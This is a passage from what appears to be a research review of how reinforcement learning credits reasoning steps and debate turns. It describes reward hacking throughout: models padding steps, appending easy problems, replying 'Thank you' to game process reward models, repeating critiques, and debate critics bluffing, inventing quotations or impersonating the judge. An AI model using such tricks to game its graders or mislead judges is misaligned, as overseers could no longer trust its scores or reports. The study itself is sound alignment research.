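*Stop Summation* traces much of this to the standard way of crediting a step in reinforcement learning, which adds its reward to the rewards of all later steps:

> sum: G(t) = r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(n)

Here r(t) is the PRM's score for step t, and n is the number of steps. The largest possible total grows with n, so a model can gain by writing more steps that score above zero. The paper's alternative uses only the lowest score:

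> minimum: G(t) = the lowest of r(t), …, r(n) for steps up to and including the worst one, and 0 for steps after it

Under this rule, extra good steps can't make up for a bad one. The table applies three ways of combining scores to the earlier example, with 1 for a step the grader passes and 0 for one it fails.

| Solution | Sum | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of five steps correct | 2 | 0.40 | 0 |
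| Each correct step split into three | 6 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Three empty steps added to the original, all passed | 5 | 0.63 | 0 |
| Everything in one step, passed by the grader | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| An opening remark and nothing else | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |

The minimum stops splitting and padding, but not the last two exploits.

Summing can reward general thinking and penalize correct work even when a PRM scores steps reasonably well. In one training example from the paper, a solution opened with three steps of general thinking, followed by six steps of actual work, some of them wrong. With summed scores, the three thinking steps received 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while every working step received a negative number, including two that the PRM had scored as correct. Training on such examples makes thinking more likely and working less likely, and the model did learn to think about problems without solving them.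 With a smoothed version of the minimum, all nine steps received small negative numbers, with the largest penalty on the first wrong step.

When trained on summed step scores, a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed at training step 25, and by step 80 its average on five mathematics tests had fallen from 39.5 percent to about 30 percent. When trained on the minimum step score, without an answer key, it reached 49.3 percent. Training with checked answers reached 48.3 percent and took roughly three times as many training steps to reach the same accuracy.

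That 49.3 percent comes from the best version of the model saved before training went wrong. At training step 270, the PRM's scores rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The model had begun replying "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or writing nothing. The PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point, so a harmless opening scores well even if it is the whole reply. Similar failures occurred in every run that relied on the PRM alone.

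Taking the minimum also means that one low step score sets the score for the whole solution. If the PRM wrongly gives a sound step a low score, the whole solution scores low too, and a model that makes a mistake and then corrects it earns no credit for the correction.

Adding answer checks on a tenth of the problems prevented the collapse, and accuracy rose to 53.3 percent. Nearly all of the improvement came from one small set of competition problems. On the other four tests, the model averaged 46.0 percent with the mixed rewards and 45.3 percent with answer checks alone, so the evidence is stronger for a gain in stability than for a gain in accuracy.

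### Fooling the grader

Other exploits depend on what the grader can recognise, so changing how the scores combine doesn't remove them.

The crudest exploit appeared in Rahman and colleagues' experiments with the PRM's overall verdict as the only reward. The model attempted the given problem, then added an unrelated one that it could already solve. The PRM evaluated the added problem and gave full marks. The reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 training steps, and accuracy on the test problems later fell to almost zero.

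The researchers stopped this by requiring each solution to contain exactly one marked answer, with nothing after it. The model then averaged 47.4 percent on six tests when trained with a PRM that explained its judgement of each step, compared with 43.9 percent when trained on the answer key. So a learned grader can work well as a reward once developers have found and blocked the obvious exploits. However, this reward depended only on the PRM's final verdict, not on individual steps.

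Repetition can also fool a grader of written criticism. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to compare two responses, write a critique and choose the better one. A model earned a reward for choosing correctly and an additional reward if its critique matched a human's closely enough. When the researchers measured the match by recall, the share of the human's points that the model also made, the model wrote as many points as it could.

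They switched to the F1 score, which also accounts for how many of the model's points match. After longer training, the model repeated identical critiques and its responses became extremely long. The reward for critiques rose while the model's choices got worse.

The paper doesn't work through why repetition increased the reward, but the reason may be how F1 is calculated. Suppose the human made two points, and the model makes one of them plus an irrelevant one. Its F1 score is 0.5, and the reward requires more than 0.5. If the model makes the matching point three times and the grader counts each one, three of its four points match, and F1 rises to 0.6. The researchers responded by telling the grader to check for repeated arguments first. This experiment is unusually close to debate, where a turn score for the critic might also reward the number of valid objections.

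A subtler exploit is to write in a style that the grader associates with good reasoning. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on hard competition problems using only PRM scores. With one PRM, the reward rose above 0.8 while accuracy stayed below 4 percent. The researchers then had the trained model's solutions reworded, with the mathematics unchanged, and the average score fell from 0.64 to 0.47. The untrained model had scored 0.25, so they attribute 43 percent of the gain to style.

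The other 57 percent shouldn't count as better reasoning either, because the answers were still almost all wrong. The problems were probably too hard for this model, so it could learn little except how to get higher scores from the PRM. A model that could solve more of them might have done better with the same reward.

Ordinary testing would have missed this weakness. When Tiwari and colleagues reworded solutions that hadn't been optimised for PRM scores, the scores barely changed, so the PRMs seemed robust to wording. Training against the PRMs exposed the particular wording that they scored highly. The same PRMs were inconsistent at detecting when a solution contained a false assumption or belonged to a different question.

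The study's other PRM used the lowest step score as the reward, and the model learned to write only an opening sentence saying it would solve the problem, which earned a perfect reward with zero accuracy. The *Stop Summation* experiments produced essentially the same failure with a different PRM, which suggests that the cause is rewarding the absence of mistakes.

### What the other remedies give up

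Gao and colleagues tested two ways of keeping PRM scores useful without letting them accumulate. The first, clipping, subtracts a threshold η from each score and sets anything positive to zero:

> clipped reward = min(score − η, 0)

With η at 0.9, a step that scores 0.95 gets a reward of 0 and one that scores 0.12 gets −0.78, so adding emoji no longer increases the total reward. But the PRM's rewards can now only be zero or negative, and they no longer distinguish an adequate step from an excellent one. On its own, a clipped reward would also favour writing as little as possible, and the reward for the right answer has to prevent that.

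The second method uses score differences. Each step earns its own score minus the score of the next step, except that the last step earns nothing from the PRM and the one before it keeps its full score. Suppose the steps of a solution score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. From the second step onwards, the rewards add up to

> (0.8 − 0.7) + (0.7 − 0.6) + 0.6 + 0 = 0.8

which is just the second step's own score. Adding 50 more steps would leave it unchanged. The cost is that the PRM gives a step no credit for the good steps that follow from it, so only the final answer can reward a step that sets up later work.

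| Reward during training | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.9% |
| Right answer | 30.6% |
| Right answer and PRM scores, after one pass | 11.2% |
| Right answer and rescaled PRM scores, after two passes | 29.7% |
| The same, after five passes | 12.4% |
| Right answer and clipped scores | 30.3% |
| Right answer and score differences | 30.7% |
| Right answer, clipping and differences combined | 31.4% |

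Rescaling the scores with the kind of normalisation that Shao and colleagues introduced with GRPO only delayed the collapse. Clipping the scores and taking differences between them prevented it, but the best combination beat the plain answer reward by less than one point, and by 0.2 points on the strongest 7-billion-parameter model in the study.

Length penalties are the most obvious remedy for padding, but they are weak. A fixed penalty per step deters filler only if it exceeds the filler's score. If the model repeats a sound step that scores 0.95, the penalty has to exceed 0.95, and then necessary steps lose reward too. Gao and colleagues confirmed with made-up solutions that a length penalty could still favour repeated steps over the original solution. Dividing the total score by the number of steps handled most of these cases better, but it could still favour a solution that repeated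 its last sentence many times. It also rewarded one-step solutions in Rahman and colleagues' experiments.

*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) found that subtracting a length penalty from the reward hurt task performance whatever the size of the penalty, while multiplying the reward by a length factor did not. A likely reason is that multiplication leaves a wrong answer's reward at zero, while subtraction can give a short wrong answer a higher reward than a long one that was closer to a solution.

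*Cliff* (2026), a method that uses the position of the first mistake, shows the same conflict in an exact form. It can give the valid opening of a wrong solution a share λ of the advantage A that a correct solution gets, and it subtracts a baseline b from every token. Each extra token in the opening then adds

> λ × A − b

to the solution's total. Padding pays whenever this is positive, so λ can be at most b/A. Since b was only about 0.05 in practice, the main experiments set λ to zero. That removes the reason to pad, but it also removes any positive credit for getting further before making a mistake, which is much of what people want from step rewards. No formula based on length can separate padding from real progress, so the method still needs a grader that can.

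Retraining the reward model addresses the grader's weaknesses directly. Cui and colleagues found it essential for their implicit step rewards, and Wang and colleagues updated their reward model at every training step, using a subset of examples with human critiques. Retraining gives up the main labor saving of a reward model, which is that people label data once and the model does the grading after that. It also needs a source of truth that the model being graded can't influence. In mathematics, an answer key provides this with little human work, but for critiques, people had to write it.

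Another approach, *VeriGate* (2026), uses PRM step scores only when the answer checker gives the model nothing to learn from, for example because every solution in a group fails. In its experiments, a PRM that fully replaced the checker favoured long, well-structured solutions with basic errors, and the restricted version did this much less. However, the model gets no step feedback on problems it sometimes solves. When every solution fails, training also relies on the PRM with no correct solution to expose errors in its scores. *Posterior-GRPO* does the opposite, counting reasoning only after a program passes its tests.

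None of these methods detects an unknown exploit when it starts. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, recommends a separate judge that plays no part in the reward. In one of its examples, the reward for correct formatting reached its maximum while accuracy stayed at zero. Only a measure outside the reward can reveal this kind of gap, and for questions without known answers, that measure would have to be a fallible judge.

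### Exploits of final-result rewards

A reward for the final result gives a model no incentive to split or pad steps for extra points, because there is only one score. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, adding an ORM's score to the answer reward left accuracy at 30.6 percent. The score didn't help because the answer key already contained what the ORM was trained to predict. Adding up the PRM's scores, however, ruined the model. Liu and colleagues suggest that PRMs are easier to exploit because their scores are noisier, possibly due to a lack of step labels.

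Appending problems also worked against Rahman and colleagues' ORM. The ORM lasted until about step 400, much longer than the PRMs, and then collapsed suddenly. Rahman and colleagues also tried rewarding agreement with the most common answer among 16 solutions. After 150 steps, the model had learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

Models can exploit even a reward that compares their output with known answers. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) describes a model that names the emotions in a recording. Its reward depended on matching a reference list and ignored synonyms, so the model listed as many emotions as it could. In the *Stop Summation* run with doubled step rewards, the immediate cause of the collapse was long, repetitive solutions that the answer checker marked correct. The model collapsed five updates after the first of these appeared. The researchers tried giving such solutions no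 reward, but the model produced kinds of repetition that their detector missed. The step rewards may also have contributed to the collapse.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) found that in programming tasks, rewarding a model for each test its program passed, instead of only for passing all of them, delayed reward hacking slightly, but not by a statistically significant amount. Longer tasks may give models more opportunities to exploit either kind of reward. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), tool-using agents exploited their graders more often as tasks grew from two linked steps to seven, with a jump at the fifth step, the first that the agents couldn't check for themselves. Models trained mainly by reinforcement learning exploited graders more than others did, but they differed in too many other ways to attribute this to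 the reward alone.

Final results are least informative when only two are possible. Wang and colleagues found that 20 to 30 percent of correct choices between two responses came with flawed critiques, even from leading models of 2025, but that this was rare on their mathematics test. A model that guesses between two options is right half the time, so rewarding correct choices also rewards many bad reasons for them. A debate judge also usually chooses between two sides. If developers trained the judge only on whether it picked the right side, it could learn equally poor reasons, which debaters could then learn to exploit.

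## How has debate training divided credit among turns?

Most debate-training experiments reward a turn according to the verdict at the end of the debate. Some give the same reward to everything a debater wrote. Others replay the debate from a particular turn, try several versions of that turn, and credit each version with the verdicts that follow. Only one of the adversarial experiments also gave each speech a separate score, and its author found the score unnecessary.

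### One speech for each side

The simplest way to avoid dividing credit is to let each debater speak only once. Anthropic's *Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, by Ansh Radhakrishnan, describes such a design. Anthropic's earlier attempts had struggled because the models didn't engage with their opponents over several rounds.

The experiment used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long passages, with the choices cut to two. The debaters, two copies of a model based on Claude 2, could read the passage, but the judge couldn't. Each debater wrote one argument for an assigned answer without seeing the other's. A program marked which quotations came from the passage, and the judge was told to trust only those.

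The reward used the judge's logits, the raw scores a language model gives to possible next words before it turns them into probabilities:

> reward for A = logit(A) − logit(B) + quality score of A's argument

B's reward flips the sign of the difference and adds the quality score of B's own argument. If the judge gives A an 80 percent chance of being right and B 20 percent, the difference is log(0.8/0.2), so A gets +1.39 and B gets −1.39 before the quality scores are added. The quality scores came from a preference model, a reward model that predicts which responses people like.

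The quality score was the only part of the reward based on one argument by itself. In further experiments, training on the verdict alone gave qualitatively similar results, which is weak evidence against turn scores. Each side gave only one speech, so the verdict already applied to a single speech and a separate score had little to add. A general measure of quality also has no particular connection to whether an argument helped the judge.

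Training made the debaters more persuasive. When Radhakrishnan also trained the judge on the correct answers, the judge's accuracy on 500 held-out questions rose from 73.1 to 77.7 percent in 50 training steps. A judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67 percent. But a given judge wasn't clearly more accurate with more skilled debaters, so most of the improvement probably came from training the judge.

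### Two versions of every speech

The credit problem returns when each debater gives more than one speech. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, used a two-turn debate on harder questions from the same dataset. Both debaters opened without seeing each other's speech, then wrote a second speech after reading both openings. The debaters were copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and the judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that the researchers had trained to give realistic confidence levels.

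To score the speeches, the researchers chose one side of each debate as the target. Each time the target spoke, it wrote two versions of its speech, and the debate continued separately from each. The opponent wrote only one speech at each point. Because the target spoke twice, this produced four complete transcripts, and the judge gave its confidence in the target's answer for each. A second speech received the confidence for its transcript as its score, and an opening received the average for the two transcripts that contained it.

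Here is an example with made-up numbers:

| Opening | Second speech | Judge's final confidence | Score of the opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | X1 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| X | X2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Y | Y1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Y | Y2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Training compares only speeches made from the same position: X with Y, X1 with X2, and Y1 with Y2. The judge leaned against the target in both debates that began with Y, but Y1 still ranks above Y2. If the debater were simply rewarded with the verdict, Y1 would share the penalty for the weak opening, Y.

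The researchers then turned each difference in score into a target for training:

> probability that X should be preferred to Y = 1 / (1 + e^(−7 × (score of X − score of Y)))

This gives 89 percent for the two openings and 80 percent for each pair of second speeches. The debater learned from these targets through a modified form of direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes a model more likely to write the better of two texts. Ordinary DPO ignores how much better that text was. In an early test, two variants that kept the size of the difference beat ordinary DPO in 71 and 67 percent of debates, and using the judge's confidence directly did slightly better. So training seems to work better when the signal includes how much a speech changed the result.

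These scores are rollout labels, like the soft labels in mathematics, but an opening gets only two rollouts and a second speech only one. The researchers relied instead on many pairs, collecting 7,512 in each of two rounds of training.

On a test of 433 questions, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the trained debaters than with the starting ones, even though the debaters were trained only to win. The trained debaters were also more informative, with 96 percent more quoted words in their speeches. Models that Arnesen and colleagues trained to persuade the judge without an opponent showed no such improvement, and quoted less as training went on.

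The second speech seems to have added little to judges' accuracy. Judges were about as accurate on one-turn debates, where neither debater can reply to the other, as on two-turn debates. In another comparison, the judge read speeches for both answers, each written without seeing the other side's arguments. It was right 75 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for real debates. Even that gap may not come from refutation, because the two sets of speeches came from differently trained models.

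Either the debaters didn't refute each other well or the judge didn't pay attention when they did. Either way, the experiment is a poor test of dividing credit between speeches, because one speech hardly affected accuracy. The researchers also didn't train a comparison model on the same two-turn debates with one shared verdict for both speeches.

### One average for each role

Kenton and colleagues contrast their work with a concurrent experiment on competition mathematics. In that experiment, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model played both proposer and critic, and a much weaker 8-billion-parameter Llama model was the judge. In the longer version, the proposer gave a solution, the critic attacked it, the proposer replied, and the critic spoke last.

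The Qwen experiment rewarded debaters only for the verdict and gave both of a debater's turns the same credit. The researchers ran eight debates on each question and subtracted the eight proposers' average reward from each proposer's reward. They did the same for the critics.

Separate averages matter when a question is harder for one role. Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss 0, and proposers win two of the eight debates. Their average reward is 0.25, so a winning proposer gets +0.75 and a losing one −0.25, which sum to zero over the eight debates. If the researchers had pooled the roles, the average would always be 0.5, since one side's win is the other's loss. A winning proposer would then get +0.5 and a losing one −0.5. The six losses would outweigh the two wins, so training would discourage most of the proposals simply because the question is hard for proposers. *SPIRAL* (2025), a method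 for training language models on zero-sum games, also keeps a separate average for each role in each game.

With the weak judge, training with a critic made proposals more accurate than training on the judge's opinion alone, but less accurate than training with an answer key. But the judge got worse. In the four-turn version, its agreement with the truth dropped sharply after the first 50 training steps, mostly because it began rejecting correct proposals. The critic had learned to attack everything in harsh, emotional language, for example by calling a complete solution incomplete.

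The proposer kept improving even though the judge rejected most of its correct work, likely because training subtracts the average score from each proposal's score. If unfair attacks lower every proposal's chance of winning by about the same amount, the average falls too, and a better proposal still scores higher than the ones it is compared with. Verdicts that are often wrong can therefore still improve the proposer, as long as they rank its proposals roughly correctly.

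In the four-turn debates, the critic also learned to agree with the proposal in its first turn and then call it incorrect in its last, when the proposer could no longer reply. Both turns received the same credit, so training strengthened both, even though they contradicted each other.

Finer credit assignment might not have prevented this. An early concession leaves the proposer with nothing to rebut, so it could well raise the critic's chance of winning, in which case a rollout label would reward the concession. The researchers blamed the rules of the game, which let the critic speak last and gave it no reason to be honest.

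This was an early result from a single random seed, and the researchers had put more effort into the debate prompts than into the prompts for the comparison without a critic. In a second run, with a judge as strong as the debaters, the different training methods produced similar accuracy. The judge again became more likely to reject correct proposals, but more slowly than in the first run.

### Many versions of one turn

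Kenton and colleagues also reward debaters with the verdict, but they compare each turn only with other attempts at the same turn. For each question, training goes through these steps:

1. Choose one turn of the debate at random.
2. Play the debate once up to that turn.
3. Write several versions of the chosen turn.
4. Continue the debate from each version to the end, with one sample of every later turn, and collect eight votes from the judge.
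5. Update the model on the versions of the chosen turn and on nothing else.

Suppose the chosen turn is the critique, and the model writes four versions in response to the same proposal:

| Critique | Votes for the proposer | Critic's reward | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 of 8 | 0.250 | −0.125 |
| 2 | 4 of 8 | 0.500 | +0.125 |
| 3 | 7 of 8 | 0.125 | −0.250 |
| 4 | 3 of 8 | 0.625 | +0.250 |

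Google DeepMind hasn't published its training algorithm, so the last column assumes that the algorithm subtracts the average, as GRPO does. All four critiques answer the same proposal, so the quality of the proposal cancels out. Critique 2 gets credit even though it only split the judge's votes evenly.

This method removes much of the problem in the introduction's tank debate, where a foolish rebuttal lowered the score of a sound proposal. The two turns still receive equal rewards, but no single update trains on both the proposal and the rebuttal. Each version of a proposal has only one continuation, so a sound proposal can still score badly if a poor rebuttal happens to follow it. This noise averages out.

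The researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model against a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on problems similar to those in the AIME. They used the answer key only for measurement, except in one comparison run. These are the highest accuracies that the proposals reached:

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after a proposal and a critique | 74.7% |
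| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45 percent of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. The gain of two points is small. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the paper's estimate of a 99.9 percent chance that debate is better is too confident, because it treats related attempts at the same question as independent.

Debate held its accuracy, while the judge-only run got worse after its peak. This is the more useful result, because developers without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training. In the judge-only run, the proposer had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent. About 90 percent of its solutions contained such comments by 30 percent of the way through training. Kenton and colleagues didn't see this in the debate runs.

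The experiment varied the judge, the prompts and the number of turns, but not the method of dividing credit among turns. It therefore shows that a critic helped, but not how much comparing single turns contributed.

### What the critics learned

The critic's default instructions were to confirm a correct solution and to attack only errors that mattered. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, because it received reward only for votes against the proposer. Different instructions, to make the strongest case against the solution, led to the same behaviour.

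Many of the trained critic's objections were useful. It pointed out steps the proposer had skipped and claims the proposer hadn't justified. It also quibbled over the wording of the problem, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. These quibbles won a few votes but rarely a majority.

The critic needed a length limit. In early runs without one, its critiques grew much longer and it won almost every debate, because the judge readily favored long answers. Kenton and colleagues write that accuracy collapsed in these runs. Limiting the visible critique to 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this, while the critic's private reasoning remained unlimited. However, a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain.

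When the critic wins nearly every debate, the debaters also have little to learn from, as when every program in a group fails its tests. If the verdict is always the same, dividing it differently among the turns doesn't help.

To see when an extra turn helps, the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. Its verdicts stayed most reliable in debates with a rebuttal, less reliable with only a critique, and least reliable with neither. Proposal accuracy followed the same order. Training with the weakened judge and a rebuttal produced proposals almost as accurate as training with the normal judge and no rebuttal. In preliminary runs, adding a rebuttal did not help the normal judge, apparently because the critique alone kept its verdicts reliable.

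The later turns in these debates were poor arguments. In debates without a rebuttal, the critic mostly bluffed. It invented quotations from the proposer's solution, falsely accused the proposer of misreading the problem, and wrote in bold and capitals. When the researchers added a rebuttal, the critic behaved much the same, and the proposer also replied with capitals and accusations.

Yet the proposals improved. Evidently a poor turn can still improve the training of an earlier one, perhaps because a bluff is less dangerous when the other side can answer it. Poor critiques may be acceptable to someone who keeps only the proposal. The result also shows that the verdict is weak evidence of a single critique's quality, since a successful bluff and a valid objection earn the same reward.

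### Searching a tree of turns

Training runs are slow and their results depend on many settings, so some researchers have looked for a quicker alternative. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), Gould, Martin and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, an AI safety research group, did not train the model. They sampled many versions of each turn and searched among them. For each question, they sampled 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution, and 20 rebuttals to each critique. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the debater, and at the end of each branch a smaller Qwen model estimated the probability that the solution was right.

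The search starts from the end of the debate and works backwards, because the value of a solution depends on the critiques that will follow it. This example has two programs, three critiques of each, and no rebuttals. The numbers are the judge's probability that the program is correct:

| | Critique 1 | Critique 2 | Critique 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.1 |
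| Program B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.5 |

The proposer does better with A against an ordinary critic, which picks a critique at random, but better with B against a critic that always finds its strongest attack. A stronger critic leads to the better program if the third critique of A found a real bug, but may lead to the worse one if that critique was a convincing bluff.

The researchers could adjust the strength of each player without sampling anything new. If a player draws n versions from a pool of N and keeps the best, the probability that it ends up with the version ranked k, counting from the worst, is

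> (k / N)^n − ((k − 1) / N)^n

With ten draws from a pool of 50, the best version has an 18 percent chance of being selected. More draws make the player stronger, and a single draw gives the ordinary model.

The tests covered 28 questions on programming, grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, and proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. On programming, choosing the solution the judge rated highest became less accurate as more solutions were sampled. Adding an ordinary critic fixed this. Adding a rebuttal helped further on programming and grid puzzles but did harm on proofs.

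Making the critic stronger had almost no overall effect on accuracy. It helped on some programming questions because the best critiques contained a numerical counterexample that the others lacked. It lowered accuracy on one question where even the best critic couldn't find a real counterexample.

One published counterexample concerns the average number of random moves needed to visit every point of a branching network. In the smallest useful case, a walker starts between two end points, and the proposed formula gives 6 moves. A weak critique also calculated 6 and concluded that the formula matched, and the judge gave the solution a 59 percent chance of being correct. A strong critique gave the correct answer as 4, and the judge's probability fell to zero.

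The correct answer is 5. The walker needs one move to reach an end and one to return to the middle. From there it needs three more on average, because half the time it goes back to the end it has already visited. So the strong critique was right to reject the formula, but its own calculation was wrong, as when someone reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes. A reward based on the verdict still gives the critique full marks.

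A follow-up analysis published with the post helps explain why stronger critics added so little. Given several critiques of a solution, one can average the judge's probability over all of them, which gives a steadier estimate of how good the solution is, or keep only the most damaging critique. Averaging helped a great deal, and selecting the most damaging critique added little beyond that, except in programming debates with a rebuttal. If this holds in training, developers would gain more from judging each proposal after several ordinary critiques than from making a single critique as damaging as possible.

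By contrast, Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that debate against a critic that didn't learn was no better than the judge alone. The two findings may be compatible. Over a long training run, a proposer can learn what a fixed critic misses, whereas a search through 50 solutions can only find weaknesses that the model already exploits by chance. Arcadia Alignment also suggests that its search may not have pushed the proposer hard enough for a stronger critic to matter. Its debaters also had no private reasoning, so critics often listed several false flaws before reaching a real one, which probably made the judge trust them less.

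### When both debaters want the right answer

Some researchers use the word "debate" for models that work together. The credit problem is the same, but neither side gains from misleading anyone. *ACC-Debate* (Estornell, Yao and colleagues, 2024) trains two models without a judge. One answers a question and the other gives feedback over five rounds. Each turn is scored much as soft labels score a step in mathematics, using rollouts and an answer key to estimate the chance that the discussion will end in the right answer.

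Sampling many versions of a turn might never produce a good one if the models are weak, so the researchers also put the correct answer in the prompt and asked the models for a turn that supported it. They then did the same with a wrong answer. Suppose the discussion succeeds 40 percent of the time after an ordinary turn and 70 percent of the time after a turn steered towards the right answer. This one turn had a large influence, a difference of 30 percentage points, so the pair becomes a training example. The researchers discarded pairs whose difference fell below a threshold.

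A trained pair of 8-billion-parameter Llama models answered 88.7 percent of yes-or-no reading questions correctly, compared with about 81 percent for debates between untrained models. Most of the gain came from training the model that answers. Accuracy was 86.7 percent when only that model was trained and 83.4 percent when only the critic was trained. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, the Llama pair gained only one or two points, and a pair of smaller Gemma models got worse.

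The critics became more willing to disagree after training, as they had in the adversarial experiments. But they earned credit only if the final answer was correct, so a bluff that misled the other model would have lowered their reward.

It is also possible to measure a critic's contribution without rollouts. Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MADA-RL*, had three small models answer a mathematics problem and then trained critics to read those answers and give their own. Leaving aside a small bonus for brevity, a critic's advantage was

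> 2 × (1 if the critic is right, otherwise 0) − 2 × (share of the first answers that were right)

A critic that answers correctly when only one of the three earlier answers was right gets +1.33. A critic that agrees with three correct answers gets 0, and one that answers wrongly after three correct answers gets −2. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests was 41.9 percent, compared with 39.9 percent for the original model.

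Pulici and colleagues describe this as training critics to improve on the first answers instead of repeating them. That may overstate the formula's effect, because the subtracted amount is the same for every response to the same three answers. Like the constant term in Setlur and colleagues' derivation, it can only reduce noise. *Beyond Solo and Consistency* (2026) targets changes in correctness more directly, by rewarding each exchange between models that turns a wrong answer into a right one and penalizing the reverse.

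Both methods compare answers before and after a turn, which requires an answer key. In an adversarial debate with no key, a developer could compare the judge's confidence before and after the turn instead, but this would reward debaters for changing the judge's mind.

### What it costs to score a turn

Replaying debates takes more computation than giving one verdict to every turn. How much more depends on how often the debate branches. Take a three-turn debate with eight samples wherever the method calls for several:

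| Method | Turns written | Turns that receive a reward | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight separate debates | 24 | 24 | 8 |
| Eight versions of one random turn | 17 on average | 8 | 8 |
| Full tree, eight versions of every turn | 584 | 584 | 512 |

Kenton and colleagues used the method in the middle row. It takes 24 turns if the random choice falls on the proposal, 17 if it falls on the critique and 10 if it falls on the rebuttal. Each useful example therefore needs about twice as many turns as in separate debates, but the comparison is cleaner. The two-turn tree used by Arnesen and colleagues is also fairly small. It has nine speeches instead of four, and six of the nine receive a score.

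A full tree grows much faster. Arcadia Alignment needed about 52,500 debater calls per question, which cost about $500, plus about $3 for the judge. The estimate for a whole training run in the Qwen experiment was about $250, for 100 steps of 512 debates each. Both budgets pay for roughly 50,000 finished debates, but the tree uses all of them on one question, while the training run spreads them over 6,400 groups of debates. The models' prices differ, but a full tree is still better suited to studying a protocol than to training on it.

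In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, debate training also took longer to reach its best accuracy than training on the judge alone. This was because they used a quarter of the usual learning rate to keep two competing roles stable, and only half of each batch trained the proposal. Adding a rebuttal reduces the proposal's share of the updates to a third.

Several of these methods label turns using rollouts, as Math-Shepherd did for steps in mathematics. Arnesen and colleagues average the judge's confidence over the debates that follow a speech, Kenton and colleagues use the votes at the end of one continuation, and Arcadia Alignment uses a whole tree of continuations. Of the experiments that score turns by rollouts, only the cooperative one by Estornell and colleagues checks the result against known answers. In the adversarial experiments, every rollout ends in a verdict, so a false claim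 that reliably persuades the judge still gets a high score.

None of the adversarial experiments trained the same debaters with the same judge, once on a verdict shared by all turns and once on replayed turns. They show that verdicts can be used to credit single turns, but they don't measure whether this works better than giving every turn the same verdict.

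## How does a debate turn differ from a reasoning step?

Without a direct test, the case for scoring turns depends on how closely a turn resembles a reasoning step. The resemblance is weak when researchers score a step by what follows it, because what follows a turn depends on an opponent and a fallible judge. A turn is much more like a step when it is a critique that names one faulty step, since the judge then has to check only that step.

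### A judge instead of an answer key

A rollout in a debate ends with a verdict from a judge who can be wrong, so the results for automatic step labels apply less well to debate turns. Math-Shepherd's rollout labels mostly agreed with human grades because a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, but a false statement in a debate leads to a loss only if the judge notices it.

Some judges notice much more than others. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had weaker models judge stronger models' answers to programming problems and grid puzzles. The proposer defended its answer either against a critic or with no critic present. For three of five pairs of models, adding the critic raised the judge's F1 score, averaged over right and wrong answers, by 7 to 16 points. Most of the gain came from catching wrong answers. The share of wrong answers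 the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while it rejected right answers about as often as it did without the critic.

For the other two pairs, the critic made no significant difference. It was about as good as the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, so it had little to add. The judge also checked the proposer's work much less often after a critic spoke, and tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of testing it. With a judge like this, a rollout label for a critique would mostly measure how readily the judge believes critics. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the three that improved were also the most capable.

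### The opponent's reply

Crossing out the sixes in 16/64 is invalid whatever the model writes next. A debater's statement is also true or false regardless of the reply, but its effect on the verdict depends on the reply. In the vacation debate from the introduction, the passport problem rules out Bali if Bob has no answer, but has no effect if he knows about the expedited service.

Suppose a critique points out a real gap in a proof. Early in training, the proposer fails to fill the gap in eight debates out of ten, and later in only one out of ten. The critique's rollout label falls from 0.8 to 0.1, although its wording and accuracy haven't changed. Rollout labels for reasoning steps also depend on the model that writes the rollouts, but developers can keep that model fixed. If they fix the opponent in a debate, the labels soon measure success against an outdated debater.

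An opponent in training keeps changing the environment a debater faces, which weakens the case for training a turn grader once and reusing it, as Lightman and colleagues did with their PRM. It also limits how far Jia and colleagues' theorem applies to debate, because the theorem assumes a fixed environment.

The effect may be small in short debates. When Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals, the judge's accuracy didn't measurably change. But they hadn't trained the debaters to debate, and a trained opponent may give better replies.

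### Opposed aims

All the steps in a solution serve the same aim, so good steps and good results tend to go together. This is probably why Uesato and colleagues' ORM could detect bad steps after training only on final answers. The two sides in a debate have opposing aims, so a sound turn can belong to the losing side.

The link is weakest when the rules assign positions. Kenton and colleagues point out that debaters in the experiments by Radhakrishnan and by Arnesen and colleagues had to argue for a wrong answer half the time. If a critic has to deny that the tank is 25 percent full, every true statement about the fraction helps its opponent. A rollout label would reward the falsehood that the judge is most likely to accept, while a grader that scored truth would penalise the critic for following the rules.

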